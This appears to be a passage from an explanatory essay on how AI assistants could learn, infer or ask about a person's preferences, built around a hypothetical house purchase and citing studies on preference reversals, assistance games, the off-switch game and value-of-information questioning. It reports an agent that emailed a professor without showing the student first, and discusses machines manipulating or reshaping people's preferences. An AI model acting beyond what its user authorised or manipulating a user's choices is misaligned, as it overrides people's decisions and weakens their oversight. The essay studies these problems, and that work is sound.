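The researchers then interviewed these 11 and pressed them to change their answers. Six changed them after a little persuasion. Three gave in only when they saw how somebody could exploit them. Suppose a student values the riskier bet at $7 and the safer one at $4, but would rather play the safer one. You sell him the riskier bet for $7, let him swap it for the safer one, which he prefers, and buy that back for $4. He has lost $3 without playing either bet, and you can start again. The last two students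 understood this and kept their answers, insisting that their answers showed how they really felt about the bets.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price bets in a different way from how they choose between them. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. That inflates the price of the bet with the $16 prize. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. A second experiment, which asked for buying prices, supported this explanation. Across 49 pairs, the size of the possible win affected only the prices, and the size of the possible loss affected only the choices. Reversals in the expected direction were less common with buying prices, though, so the effect depends partly on how the researcher asks for a price.

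Many psychologists conclude that people often construct their preferences while choosing instead of retrieving them from memory, and that these preferences depend on how the choice is presented. Practice doesn't seem to prevent this. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same reversals among customers of a Las Vegas casino. Kim and Hoffman, in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, let people watch the lotteries played before they decided, which made the reversals less common but didn't eliminate them.

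Ana's machine could easily run into this problem. Suppose she has often chosen dependable places over exciting ones, but told estate agents she would pay more for a house by the sea than for a terraced house. A machine that learned from her choices would buy the terraced house, and one that learned from her prices would buy the house by the sea. More records of each kind would make each machine more confident without resolving the conflict.

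### Are there stable values underneath?

One reply is that people's values stay the same even when their answers vary. Every student in these experiments presumably wanted to win money. If one bet had offered a bigger prize at better odds, nearly all would surely have chosen it and priced it higher. The researchers matched the expected values, so they tested people where a reversal was most likely. This limits what the experiments can show about preferences in general. But the students didn't think of these choices as close, which suggests that how strongly someone feels doesn't always show whether a preference will hold when the question changes.

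Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, found that people take longer over choices that they later contradict when they set prices. They attribute this to real but imprecise preferences and a tendency to overprice long shots. If they are right, the machine should trust Ana's choices more than her prices. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* reports that choices are highly regular, as are valuations, but concludes that the two tasks seem to involve very different mental processes. The machine would then have two orderly records of Ana that disagree. Deciding that one is her preference and the other a mistake requires a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

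Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model that allows for both stable values and constructed preferences. In it, a person judges the options by several separate values, weighs these judgments against each other where she can, and then decides. Ana might judge the house by how near it is to her sister, how it would affect her singing and how much it costs. These concerns could stay the same from year to year, but she might work out how much weight to give each one only when she has to choose, and the weights could depend on which concern she thinks about first.

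This seems the most plausible reading of the experiments. On this reading, a machine can learn a great deal about what matters to Ana, and can often predict her choice when most of her values favour the same option. But when her values conflict in a way she has never had to resolve, she may have no weighting of them for the machine to learn.

### Neither better, worse nor equal

The philosopher Ruth Chang gives another reason why there might be no answer to find. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she argues that two options can be on a par, which means that we can compare them, but neither is better and they aren't equally good.

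The usual test of whether two options are equally good is to improve one slightly. Suppose Ana has thought hard about the house and the flat and finds neither better. If they were exactly equal, a €500 discount on the house would make it better than the flat. But she would probably find the choice as hard as before, so it seems they weren't equal.

But the same thing would happen if one option were better and Ana couldn't tell which, since €500 wouldn't remove her doubt. So the test can't prove Chang's claim that ignorance isn't what makes such choices hard. Her claim looks stronger when we consider what Ana might not know. A surveyor can find out whether the cellar floods, but once Ana knows as much as anyone could about both lives, it's hard to see what hidden fact about her would show that her sister matters more than her choir.

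Other philosophers say that in hard choices the options can't be compared. Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, replies that a choice is justified only if some comparison between the options supports it. If the options couldn't be compared, people who agonise over a hard choice would be looking for a justification that couldn't exist, and she finds it implausible that they are all making that mistake.

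When two options are on a par, Chang thinks a person can settle the matter by committing to one. Philosophy Break's *Ruth Chang on Making Difficult Life Decisions* quotes her as saying that we have the power to create "will-based reasons". Oxford's Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities describes this as considering the values on each side and committing ourselves to caring about some more than others. This differs from tossing a coin because Ana would be deciding what sort of person to be. If she committed to life by the sea, she would gain a new reason to buy the house.

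Chang writes about what people have reason to choose, which isn't quite the same as what they prefer. But if she is right, the preference the machine needs may not exist until Ana commits herself, and correctly predicting that commitment would not make it for her.

On this view the machine still has some guidance, because Ana has already made some commitments. Her note that she would rather keep renting than live more than an hour from her sister may be one. Before she sailed, she could also have committed herself to a rule for hard cases, such as "if it's close, choose whatever keeps me nearer my family". The machine could follow that rule without finding a hidden ranking. It would still have to recognise which cases are close, and Ana might make an exception if she saw the actual house.

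### Acting on a ranking with gaps

Even if Ana can't rank the house against the flat, she can rank a lot of other things. Suppose the machine scores three options on the things she cares about:

| Option | Near her sister | City life | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| House at the asking price | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| House at a lower price, with repairs | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Staying in the flat | 2 | 8 | 7 |

The machine ranks one option above another only if the first is at least as good in every column and better in at least one, without adding up the scores. The house at a lower price then ranks above the same house at the asking price, while the flat ranks neither above nor below either. This ranking doesn't settle whether Ana should move, but it rules out paying the asking price if the seller would take less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representations of this sort, which give an option several numbers,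 or a range, instead of a single utility.

A machine with gaps in its ranking can go wrong when it makes several decisions in a row. It might secure the lower price, give it up to keep the flat, and later give up the flat to buy the house at the asking price. The ranking permits each of these choices, but Ana would end up paying more for the same house, without the repairs. Decision theorists have used sequences like this to argue that rational preferences must be complete. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites work by Thornley and Petersen showing that a machine can avoid this outcome by following a simple rule, which is to never accept anything worse than an option it has already turned down. So a machine can leave the gaps in Ana's preferences unfilled without letting other people exploit them.

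How much this helps depends on where the gaps are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that in narrow matters, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people can often weigh their values well enough to rank all their options. Their example of a gap is a choice between remaining at severe risk of poverty in a democracy and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. So the machine can safely renew Ana's home insurance, but it may well be unable to decide where she should live, which is the decision the seller wants from it.

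An engineer could have the machine fill such gaps itself, perhaps by adding up the columns. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that it might then reliably steer people towards particular careers or ways of life before they have formed any preference between them. Ana's machine would keep steering her towards the sea, or towards staying in the city, because of a weighting she never chose.

### Experiences nobody can judge beforehand

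The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that imagining both lives, as Ana might want to do, can't settle some choices. Her best-known example is having a first child. According to Paul, nobody can know what being a parent will be like for them until they become one. The experience may also change what they care about most, so someone who dreads losing her free evenings may later hardly think about them. For both reasons, she can't assign a utility to being a parent before she makes the choice.

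This goes further than the example of the adviser who lost her taste for the choir. Paul argues that the actual person can't take the adviser's view at all without first having the experience. A house in a new town is a milder case. Ana has lived with her sister before and knows what a small town is like, so she can imagine much of it. But ten years there could change her about as much as parenthood changes some people.

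Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who works on decision theory, answers that we can be uncertain about our own future utilities, just as we are about the weather. Even if Ana doesn't know what life by the sea would be worth to her, she can list the possible values, give each a probability, and take the average.

Let's say staying in the flat is worth 3. Ana has a 60% chance of coming to love the town, which would make the move worth 10, and a 40% chance of coming to hate it, which would make it worth −5. The expected value of the move is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4, so she should go.

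The probabilities would have to come mostly from other people who have made similar moves. Paul objects that deciding this way means setting aside your own point of view in one of the most personal decisions of your life. This is a serious objection to Ana using the method herself, but it has less force against a machine, which decides from the outside whatever method it uses. The machine would still be relying on people who resemble Ana, so, like the Patient Preference Predictor, it might judge her wrongly if she is unusual.

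A more technical difficulty is that the two future Anas may not share a scale. The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so the theory allows us to shrink the scale of the Ana who loves the town until her 10 becomes an 8. The move would then be worth 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 5 = 2.8, and Ana should stay in the flat. Anyone using Pettigrew's method therefore needs a way to compare how much things matter to a person before and after she changes, and also has to decide how much each of those selves should count.

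Pettigrew's reply shows that Ana, or a machine, can act sensibly without knowing what she will come to want, but not that she already has a preference between the two lives. The figure of 4 is a way of coping with her uncertainty, and the machine couldn't have discovered it by reading her correspondence.

### Norms for an assistant in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat gaps, construction and change as parts of a wider problem. They call an approach "preferentist" if it models people as roughly maximising a utility function, takes expected utility as the standard of rationality, and tries to make machines satisfy people's preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, gives some idea of how common this approach is. Most of the papers didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

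They object that preferences leave out the reasons behind them, and also that the reward functions used in inverse reinforcement learning score each moment separately. Suppose Ana promised a friend in the spring that he could store his piano in her flat until Christmas. Whether it is wrong for her to move out in November depends on what she said months before, so a reward function can reflect it only if an engineer has included outstanding promises in the description of her situation.

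They also object that expected utility theory requires preferences to be consistent but gives no way to judge which ones are worth satisfying. Some people's preferences adapt to oppression or addiction. Other people change their values on purpose, for example by practising an art until they can appreciate it. The later preferences aren't necessarily better informed than the earlier ones, so the third view gives no reason to follow them. A designer can't just record the earlier preferences and keep to them either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises current training methods for this, since they optimise a model against a static snapshot of preferences while the user and the world keep changing.

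Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a machine should follow the norms that suit its role. A translation program should meet the standards of good translation, and a general assistant should do what a good assistant would do. They think developers already do something like this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the sort of answer those people favour. The people comparing answers are mostly judging whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than saying what they want for themselves, although researchers usually describe their comparisons as preferences.

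On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what somebody wants, and doesn't apply a preference from one setting in another without good reason. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and stays neutral about which option is best. It understands the person's values, which may take priority over a particular request, and lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might refuse to help with a plan to hurt somebody. *Positive Alignment* (2026) similarly allows a role's standards to sometimes override preferences.

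That could let a machine overrule people, which is Wright's (2023) worry in *Humanity Compatible*. She imagines that fear of pain makes her refuse a medical treatment she needs. A machine that tries to satisfy her preferences might conclude that she really wants the treatment, and then force or manipulate her into having it. Following Kant, Wright thinks the machine should first respect her decision and only then help her with her fear. An account of good assistance needs a rule for such cases, because respecting a person's values can require the opposite of respecting their decision.

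### The house offer under those norms

A good assistant would normally send Ana the letter, the survey and a fair account of both sides, and leave the decision about her house to her. It can't do that while she is on the ship, and doing nothing wouldn't be neutral, because silence amounts to declining.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't discuss a case like this, but their norms suggest that the machine should try to keep the decision open for Ana. It could ask the seller to wait until she comes home and perhaps offer a small fee for holding the house. If he wanted a firmer commitment, it could make a lower offer, on condition that he repairs the cellar and that Ana confirms the purchase. This is close to the offer a machine would make on the third view, except that the machine doesn't claim to know whether a better-informed Ana would want the house.

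The seller may refuse all of this and insist on a final answer. A human assistant would probably decline, on the principle that you don't commit somebody to a house she has never heard of unless she has clearly authorised you to. Ana would then lose a home near her sister and might never find another like it. But she would still have her flat and could go on looking, whereas buying might tie her down for decades. The machine can use this principle to decide which mistake to risk when it can't rank the two lives.

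Ana might have preferred a bolder assistant, since she put the machine in charge of her house search when, if she had wanted only caution, she could have waited until she got back. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to agree on the norms for each kind of machine, and they leave the details to society. A norm against ever buying a home without the user's approval would protect many people from bad purchases, but it would also bind a user who had knowingly asked for the opposite. If the norm made an exception for such users, the machine would have to work out whether Ana was one of them.

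The assistant would also need information about Ana's love of the choir, how much she misses her sister and her dislike of wasting money, because without it the assistant couldn't distinguish a hard choice from an easy one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, and treat this as a separate task from learning how to help. Under their proposal, the assistant doesn't have to complete Ana's ranking, but it still has to find out which parts of the ranking exist.

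## Fifth view: leave the choice with the person and have the machine ask

Asking Ana is the easiest way to find out which parts of her ranking exist. On the fifth view, the machine should act when it is confident of what she wants, ask her when it isn't, and leave the decision with her.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the best-known case for this view. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he objects to the usual way of building AI systems, in which engineers fix an objective and the machine pursues it. Nobody can write down everything they care about, so a capable machine with a fixed objective may sacrifice something its owner forgot to mention. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes three principles instead. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human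 behaviour, including people's answers and instructions.

A machine that asks doesn't need a complete ranking from Ana. If she has no preference yet between the house and the flat, she can form one when asked, and make for herself the kind of commitment that Chang describes. Annoni's complaint that a prediction leaves the person out of the decision doesn't apply. The machine can also send her the letter and the survey with its question, which gives her most of the benefit of the third view without anyone having to simulate a better-informed Ana.

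### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a mathematical model, now known as an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot, and the following parts:

- a set of states of the world
- a set of actions for each player, with the probability that each pair of actions leads from one state to another
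- a reward function R(s, aH, aR; θ), which gives a number to each state s and pair of actions aH and aR, and depends on θ, the human's preferences
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ
- a discount factor, which lets later rewards count for less

At the start, the human observes θ and the robot doesn't, but both know the probability of each value. At every step, both see the state, act, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, calculated from the human's θ.

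Because the payoff is shared, the robot doesn't copy the human's desires. If it learns that Ana wants coffee in the morning, it makes her coffee and doesn't try to get any for itself.

The shared payoff also gives the human a reason to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a person who wants both paperclips and staples. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot might then infer that she mainly wants staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, they are worth only 1.00, but the robot can infer that she likes both about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are then worth 0.02 less to her, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

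A program that assumes people act as if nobody were watching would miss this signal. Ana's page of notes is a similar signal, since she wrote it for the machine and chose what to include. The machine can reasonably give a lot of weight to her mention of her sister.

The game assumes the human knows her preferences and that they don't change. Some recent versions, such as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), still assume she knows the objective from the start. If the sceptics are right about Ana, that assumption is false for the choice that matters most. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a person who doesn't know what she likes and finds out by trying things, while the robot sees only what she tries. They found that people who choose better on their own don't necessarily do better with the robot's help, because a different way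 of choosing may reveal more to the robot about what they have discovered.

The game is also hard to solve. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for playing it repeatedly. If both players follow these algorithms, their average result over many rounds approaches at least 63% of what the best joint plan would have achieved. This could be useful for groceries, which Ana buys often, but less so for a house, which she may buy only once.

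### What Ana's answer is worth

Suppose now that Ana's ship has a telephone and that the seller has agreed to repair the cellar. The machine estimates a 70% chance that she wants the house. Buying it is worth +10 to her if she wants it and −20 if she doesn't, and declining is worth 0. Asking her first subtracts 1, because it interrupts her.

| What the machine does | She wants it (70%) | She doesn't (30%) | Average |
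|---|---|---|---|
| Buys | +10 | −20 | 1 |
| Declines | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks and does as she says | +9 | −1 | 6 |

Although the machine estimates that she probably wants the house, it does much better by asking. Almost all of the gain comes from the 30% of cases in which she would have said no.

The same arithmetic shows when the machine should decide without asking. If it were more than 95% sure that she wanted the house, it should buy it, because the average loss from an unwanted purchase would be under 0.05 × 20 = 1 point, less than the loss from asking. If it were less than 10% sure, it should decline. Between these two figures it should ask. A guess about a new kettle might gain or lose only half a point, so no answer could be worth the interruption.

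In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) prove a general version of this. Their robot can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to stop it. If she stops it exactly when the action would be bad for her, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better when the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad. The advantage of waiting is the smaller of the average benefit from good actions allowed and the average harm from bad actions prevented. For Ana's house, these are 0.7 × 10 = 7 and 0.3 × 20 = 6, so waiting is worth 6 more than the next best option, or 5 after subtracting 1 for asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reasoning "exactly analogous" to an older theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

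### When her answer may be wrong

The calculation so far assumes that Ana always answers correctly. Suppose instead that she gives the right answer only 80% of the time, whether or not she wants the house. She then approves a house she wants with probability 0.7 × 0.8, which adds 5.6 to the average, and one she doesn't want with probability 0.3 × 0.2, which takes away 1.2. Subtracting 1 for asking leaves an average of 3.4, still well above the 1 from buying without asking.

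If she were right only 60% of the time, asking would yield 0.8, and the machine would do better to buy the house without asking her. Asking is the better choice only if she is right more than about 62% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. They also show that a robot that is certain what a person wants has no reason to wait for her decision unless she never makes a mistake.

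So a machine that asks Ana needs to estimate how reliable she is, and it can't do that from her past choices without the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. If it counted her two hasty signatures as evidence of unreliability, it might estimate her reliability at 60% and stop asking, when the true figure is 80%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model people as noisily rational. In this model, people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. But Ana's known mistakes were about where to live, and she made them when an agent was hurrying her. If the machine sends her the survey and gets her a week to think, her answer will probably be more reliable than one she gave within the seller's two days.

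### The value of choosing later

Even if the machine has copied a person's present preferences perfectly, asking her is useful because she may not be sure what she will want later. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) analyses this through choices between menus, which are sets of options from which a person will later pick one. Someone unsure what she will pick may strictly prefer a menu of two items to either item alone, while someone who already knows gains nothing from having other items on the menu.

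Suppose Ana won't know whether she is ready to leave the city until she gets home. She thinks there is a 60% chance she will be ready.

| What she can have | Ready to leave (60%) | Not ready (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The house | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| The flat | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Her choice of the two | 10 | 8 | 9.2 |

Ana prefers the house today, and a machine that acted on that preference would give her 6.8 on average. If it kept both options open until she came home, she would get 9.2. She could therefore rationally give up to 2.4 to have the seller wait, even though she already has a preference and the machine knows it.

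The figure of 2.4 depends on putting both future Anas on the same scale, which was also a problem for Pettigrew's method. But leaving the choice open has an advantage even without a shared scale. If waiting has no downside, each future Ana gets whichever home she likes better, so she can't do worse than if the machine had chosen today.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended this analysis, which Kreps had reinterpreted as a model of contingencies that people can't foresee. In their model, a person acts as if she had beliefs about what her future preferences might be, and she wants to leave room for them. The model also allows her to sometimes prefer a smaller menu. For example, Ana knows that she signs too quickly under pressure, so she might tell the machine never to show her an offer with a two-day deadline. Asking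 her about such an offer would then go against her wishes.

People may also overlook some things they could come to want. *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) compares how a person values menus beforehand with what she later picks from them. This can show whether she foresaw her later choices correctly or missed some possibilities entirely. If it never occurred to Ana that her sister might move, she would have seen little point in the machine asking her about distant houses. Her instructions from before the voyage may therefore understate how much she would value being asked.

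### Agents that work out when to ask

Engineers have built agents that make a rough version of the calculation about Ana's answer. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) describe one such method, REVOIR, in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. A language model guesses several things the user might want and scores how well each guess fits the conversation so far. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve what the agent does next. The agent asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

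This differs from asking about whatever the agent is most uncertain of. Ana's machine may be unable to predict what colour she would paint the kitchen, but the answer wouldn't affect whether it should buy the house.

In one test, agents planned cooking tasks in a simulated home for users with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied about half of these preferences, roughly as many as an agent that always asked, while asking about one-eleventh as many questions. When it also received examples of other users, it satisfied 56% to 59%, compared with 44% for a model trained on the task. Language models played the users in these tests, so it isn't yet clear how well the method would work with real people.

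Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, took a similar approach to tasks including booking flights and diagnosing illnesses. Their method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned rules for each task.

Better reasoning doesn't seem to make an agent more likely to ask. In a second test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave agents ambiguous questions. Agents using ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification when the researchers turned up the reasoning effort. They seemed to spend the extra effort composing an answer rather than checking whether they had understood the question.

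When the researchers also let users correct an answer after receiving it, REVOIR asked for less clarification overall, because acting first and accepting a correction was often just as good. Ana's machine could handle her groceries that way and let her change the order, but it couldn't do the same with a house.

### A market in which no agent could ask

Some of the clearest evidence of what happens when agents act without checking with people comes from a market that the AI company Anthropic set up for its own staff in December 2025. *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 employees each received $100 and an agent run by Anthropic's model Claude. In interviews of less than ten minutes, Claude asked them what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. The agents then advertised goods, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186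 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. Anthropic doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

Participants were broadly satisfied. They rated the deals at about 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But they were volunteers from the company that makes the agents, and most had little to lose because the median price was only $12.

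Participants' satisfaction was also a poor guide to how well the agents had served them. Anthropic ran three more copies of the market for research. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus made about two more deals per person. For the same item, it got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. It sold one broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

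This is a problem for anyone who hopes the person will catch the machine's errors. If Ana came home to a house she liked, she might never learn that a better agent would have got it for less.

One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Anthropic found it a little uncanny that the agent had modeled his preferences so accurately. But he presumably wanted a board like this only if he didn't already own one. People rarely state such conditions because other people take them for granted. Without the condition, a more accurate model of his taste made the mistake more likely, since the board that suited him best was the one he had already chosen. Ana's machine would make the same kind of mistake if it stored her note about her sister as a maximum distance from her sister's present flat. It would then reject the house even though her sister was about to move nearby.

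A single question would have prevented the purchase, but the agent would have needed a reason to ask it. A machine that calculates the value of asking must consider how it might be wrong. If it never considers that the man might already own the board, the calculation gives the question no value. REVOIR has the same weakness, since it can weigh only the guesses that its language model proposes.

### Regret over actions nobody approved

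People can object even to a good result if they didn't approve the action that produced it. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages from the user's computer. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing the student first. All 20 students brought this up when the researchers asked what had been confusing or risky. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their wish for the agent to ask first at 4.65 and their trust in it at 3.10, the lowest trust rating of the five tasks.

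Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret. The person thinks the agent did the job reasonably well but regrets that it acted beyond what they would have authorised. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review first.

High stakes alone didn't produce this reaction. The students also had the agent check which version of an assignment they should submit, a task the researchers designed as the most serious of the five. The wish for approval was only 2.40 for that task, probably because the agent just gave advice, which the student could check before submitting. The email reached another person and couldn't be taken back. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks differed in several ways, so the study can't show which difference mattered. The students also rated the email task less successful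 than the others, at 3.70 compared with at least 4.30, so some of their unease may have been about the email itself.

If Ana is like these students, the calculation about the house omits how much she would mind not being asked. If buying without her approval would bother her by 3 points, whether or not she turned out to want the house, then buying without asking would be worth 1 − 3 = −2 on average, which is worse than declining. She did authorise the machine to search for a house, but the student who had told the agent to send the email had also given permission.

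### When the machine can't ask, or shouldn't rely on the answer

Ana's ship has no telephone, so the machine can't ask her before the seller's deadline. Russell accepts that if a machine can't learn anything more about a person's preferences, it may as well treat their average as a fixed objective. In that case the fifth view leads to the same choice as the first. Leaving aside how Ana would feel about not being consulted, the machine should buy the house, because an average of 1 is better than 0.

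Buying is better than declining only if the chance that Ana wants the house is above two-thirds, so an estimate of 65% instead of 70% would reverse the decision. The fifth view doesn't provide a way to make this estimate, so the machine has to infer it from her choices or predict it from her records, with all the difficulties of the first two views.

The machine could still try to delay the decision until Ana came home. If the seller agreed to wait in return for a fee worth 2 points to Ana, the average would be 7 − 1 − 2 = 4. The machine could also have asked her more questions before she sailed, as the agent for planning future care did when it talked people through imagined emergencies. But it would have had to think of a town that Ana had never considered.

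If the person has died, waiting will not help. The machine can only follow the instructions the person left and estimate the rest, and keeping options open is useful only if somebody else will eventually choose between them. An unconscious patient who may recover is closer to Ana's position, but the treatment may be too urgent to delay.

People who can answer may not want to answer very often. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected complaints about agents from online forums. It begins with a user who checks most of an agent's actions because it strays so often, and finds that this takes several times longer than doing the work alone. The calculation for the house subtracted 1 point for a question, but the fiftieth question of the day would burden Ana more than the first, and she would probably answer it with less care. Asking only about the most serious matters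 might keep the number down, but the machine would have to recognise those matters, and the users whom Mittal and colleagues surveyed thought that the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice.

The machine must also choose between possible interruptions. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) imagines an assistant that notices an urgent warning from work, messages about a school event and a sign that its user hasn't moved for hours. Each might deserve the user's attention, but an assistant that raises all three at once has failed to judge what matters.

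The way the machine asks a question can also affect the answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students ranked the same two bets differently depending on whether they chose one or named a price for each. Ana might say yes to a house if the machine asked whether she wanted to live near her sister, and no to the same house if it asked whether she wanted to give up her choir. The calculation was based on her answer being right 80% of the time, but if she has no settled preference, her answer can't be right or wrong. Whoever words the question then has some control over what she decides, and Russell warns that a machine might gradually shape people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

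The machine could ask the question both ways and act only if the answers agreed. This would take more of Ana's time, and even if the two answers matched, a third wording might get a different one. Conflicting answers would at least show that she hadn't made up her mind, and the machine could then ask the seller for more time before asking her again.

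## Are a person's preferences stable enough to be copied?

People can also give conflicting answers to identically worded questions. Ana may say on Monday that she would give up her choir to live by the sea, and on Thursday that she wouldn't. This is a problem for a machine that has learned her utility function or that predicts her choices, because both methods need what the machine learned about her to still be true when it acts. If Ana forms some preferences only while choosing, as the sceptics argue, it isn't surprising that her answer changes.

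Researchers measure the stability of preferences with test-retest agreement, which is how often a person gives the same answer when asked a question again later. A low figure can mean that Ana was tired and made a mistake, that she has changed her mind for good, or that her answer depends on something temporary, such as hunger. A machine should respond differently in each case.

### The same kidney patients, several times over

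Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, had people decide which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, years of life the transplant would add, and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs, and participants could complete up to five sessions, about two days apart. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the facts in a new order so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results come from the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks. People who complete that many sessions may well be more consistent than most.

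For each repeated pair, the researchers identified which patient a participant usually chose and counted how often the participant chose the other one. On average, this happened 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Participants were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were evenly split. They also changed their answers more often if they weighed many facts or took longer to decide.

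The measure slightly overstates people's consistency. Someone who was shown a pair six times and tossed a coin each time would depart from her "usual" answer only about a third of the time, rather than half, because the same six tosses determine which answer counts as usual.

Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers from each session, then checked how often a person's models from two sessions predicted the same choice in 10,000 new pairs of patients, after correcting for chance agreement. Agreement tended to fall as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12, so the drift over a week or so was slight on average.

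Unsteady people were harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate model on each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. The difference was 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model that they trained on everyone's answers together, but it made more errors than the personal models in every group.

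Some of this difference is unavoidable, because no machine can predict random choices. It is more worrying that, for the unsteady group, a model trained on one session made more and more errors about later sessions in three of the four tests. Carelessness would explain this increase only if people became more careless over time.

### Moral change or noise?

Keswani and colleagues think a machine should follow what they call legitimate changes in a participant's choices, such as coming to think that a patient's criminal record shouldn't count, and ignore mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong patient at the end of a long session. But the two can look the same in a list of choices.

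The steadier participants, for example, relied more and more on whichever fact mattered most to them. If they did this because they were tired, the machine should learn from their early answers, when they were considering everything. If they were working out what they really thought, it should learn from the late ones. Similarly, in her last month of looking at flats, Ana viewed only places near a tram stop. She may have realised that little else mattered to her, or she may have been tired of looking.

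Some training methods give more weight to a person's latest answers, which suits real changes in preference, while others tolerate wrong answers, which suits noise. An engineer has to know which she is dealing with before she can choose a method. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, applied to choices made at different times, because the machine needs an assumption about which of Ana's choices to trust.

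Keswani and colleagues conclude that people's choices aren't enough, and that researchers should also collect their reasons. This would help, though people's accounts of their reasons have problems too. According to the extended version of *Moral Change or Noise?*, participants who completed all five sessions rated how much each fact had influenced them. The ratings differed most from the weights in the fitted models among the people with the steadiest answers. Judging by the models, these people used few facts, but they reported using more. Either they were wrong about their own reasoning or the models missed part of it.

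### How a machine could match Ana better than she matches herself

Noise by itself is less of an obstacle than it seems. Suppose Ana has a usual answer to a yes-or-no question, and gives it with probability p each time, regardless of what she said before. Two of her answers agree if both are the usual one or both are the unusual one, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose a person answers a question with two options, and gives her usual answer 90% of the time. If she is asked twice and her answers are independent, they will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). A machine that always gives her usual answer will match any one of her answers 90% of the time.

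We can also work backwards from the agreement to p:

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If Ana gives the same answer 80% of the time, the square root is √0.6, or about 0.775, and p is about 0.89. So a machine that always gave her usual answers would match her 89% of the time, while she would match her own earlier answers only 80% of the time. This is because either of Ana's two answers might be a slip, while the machine's answers contain none.

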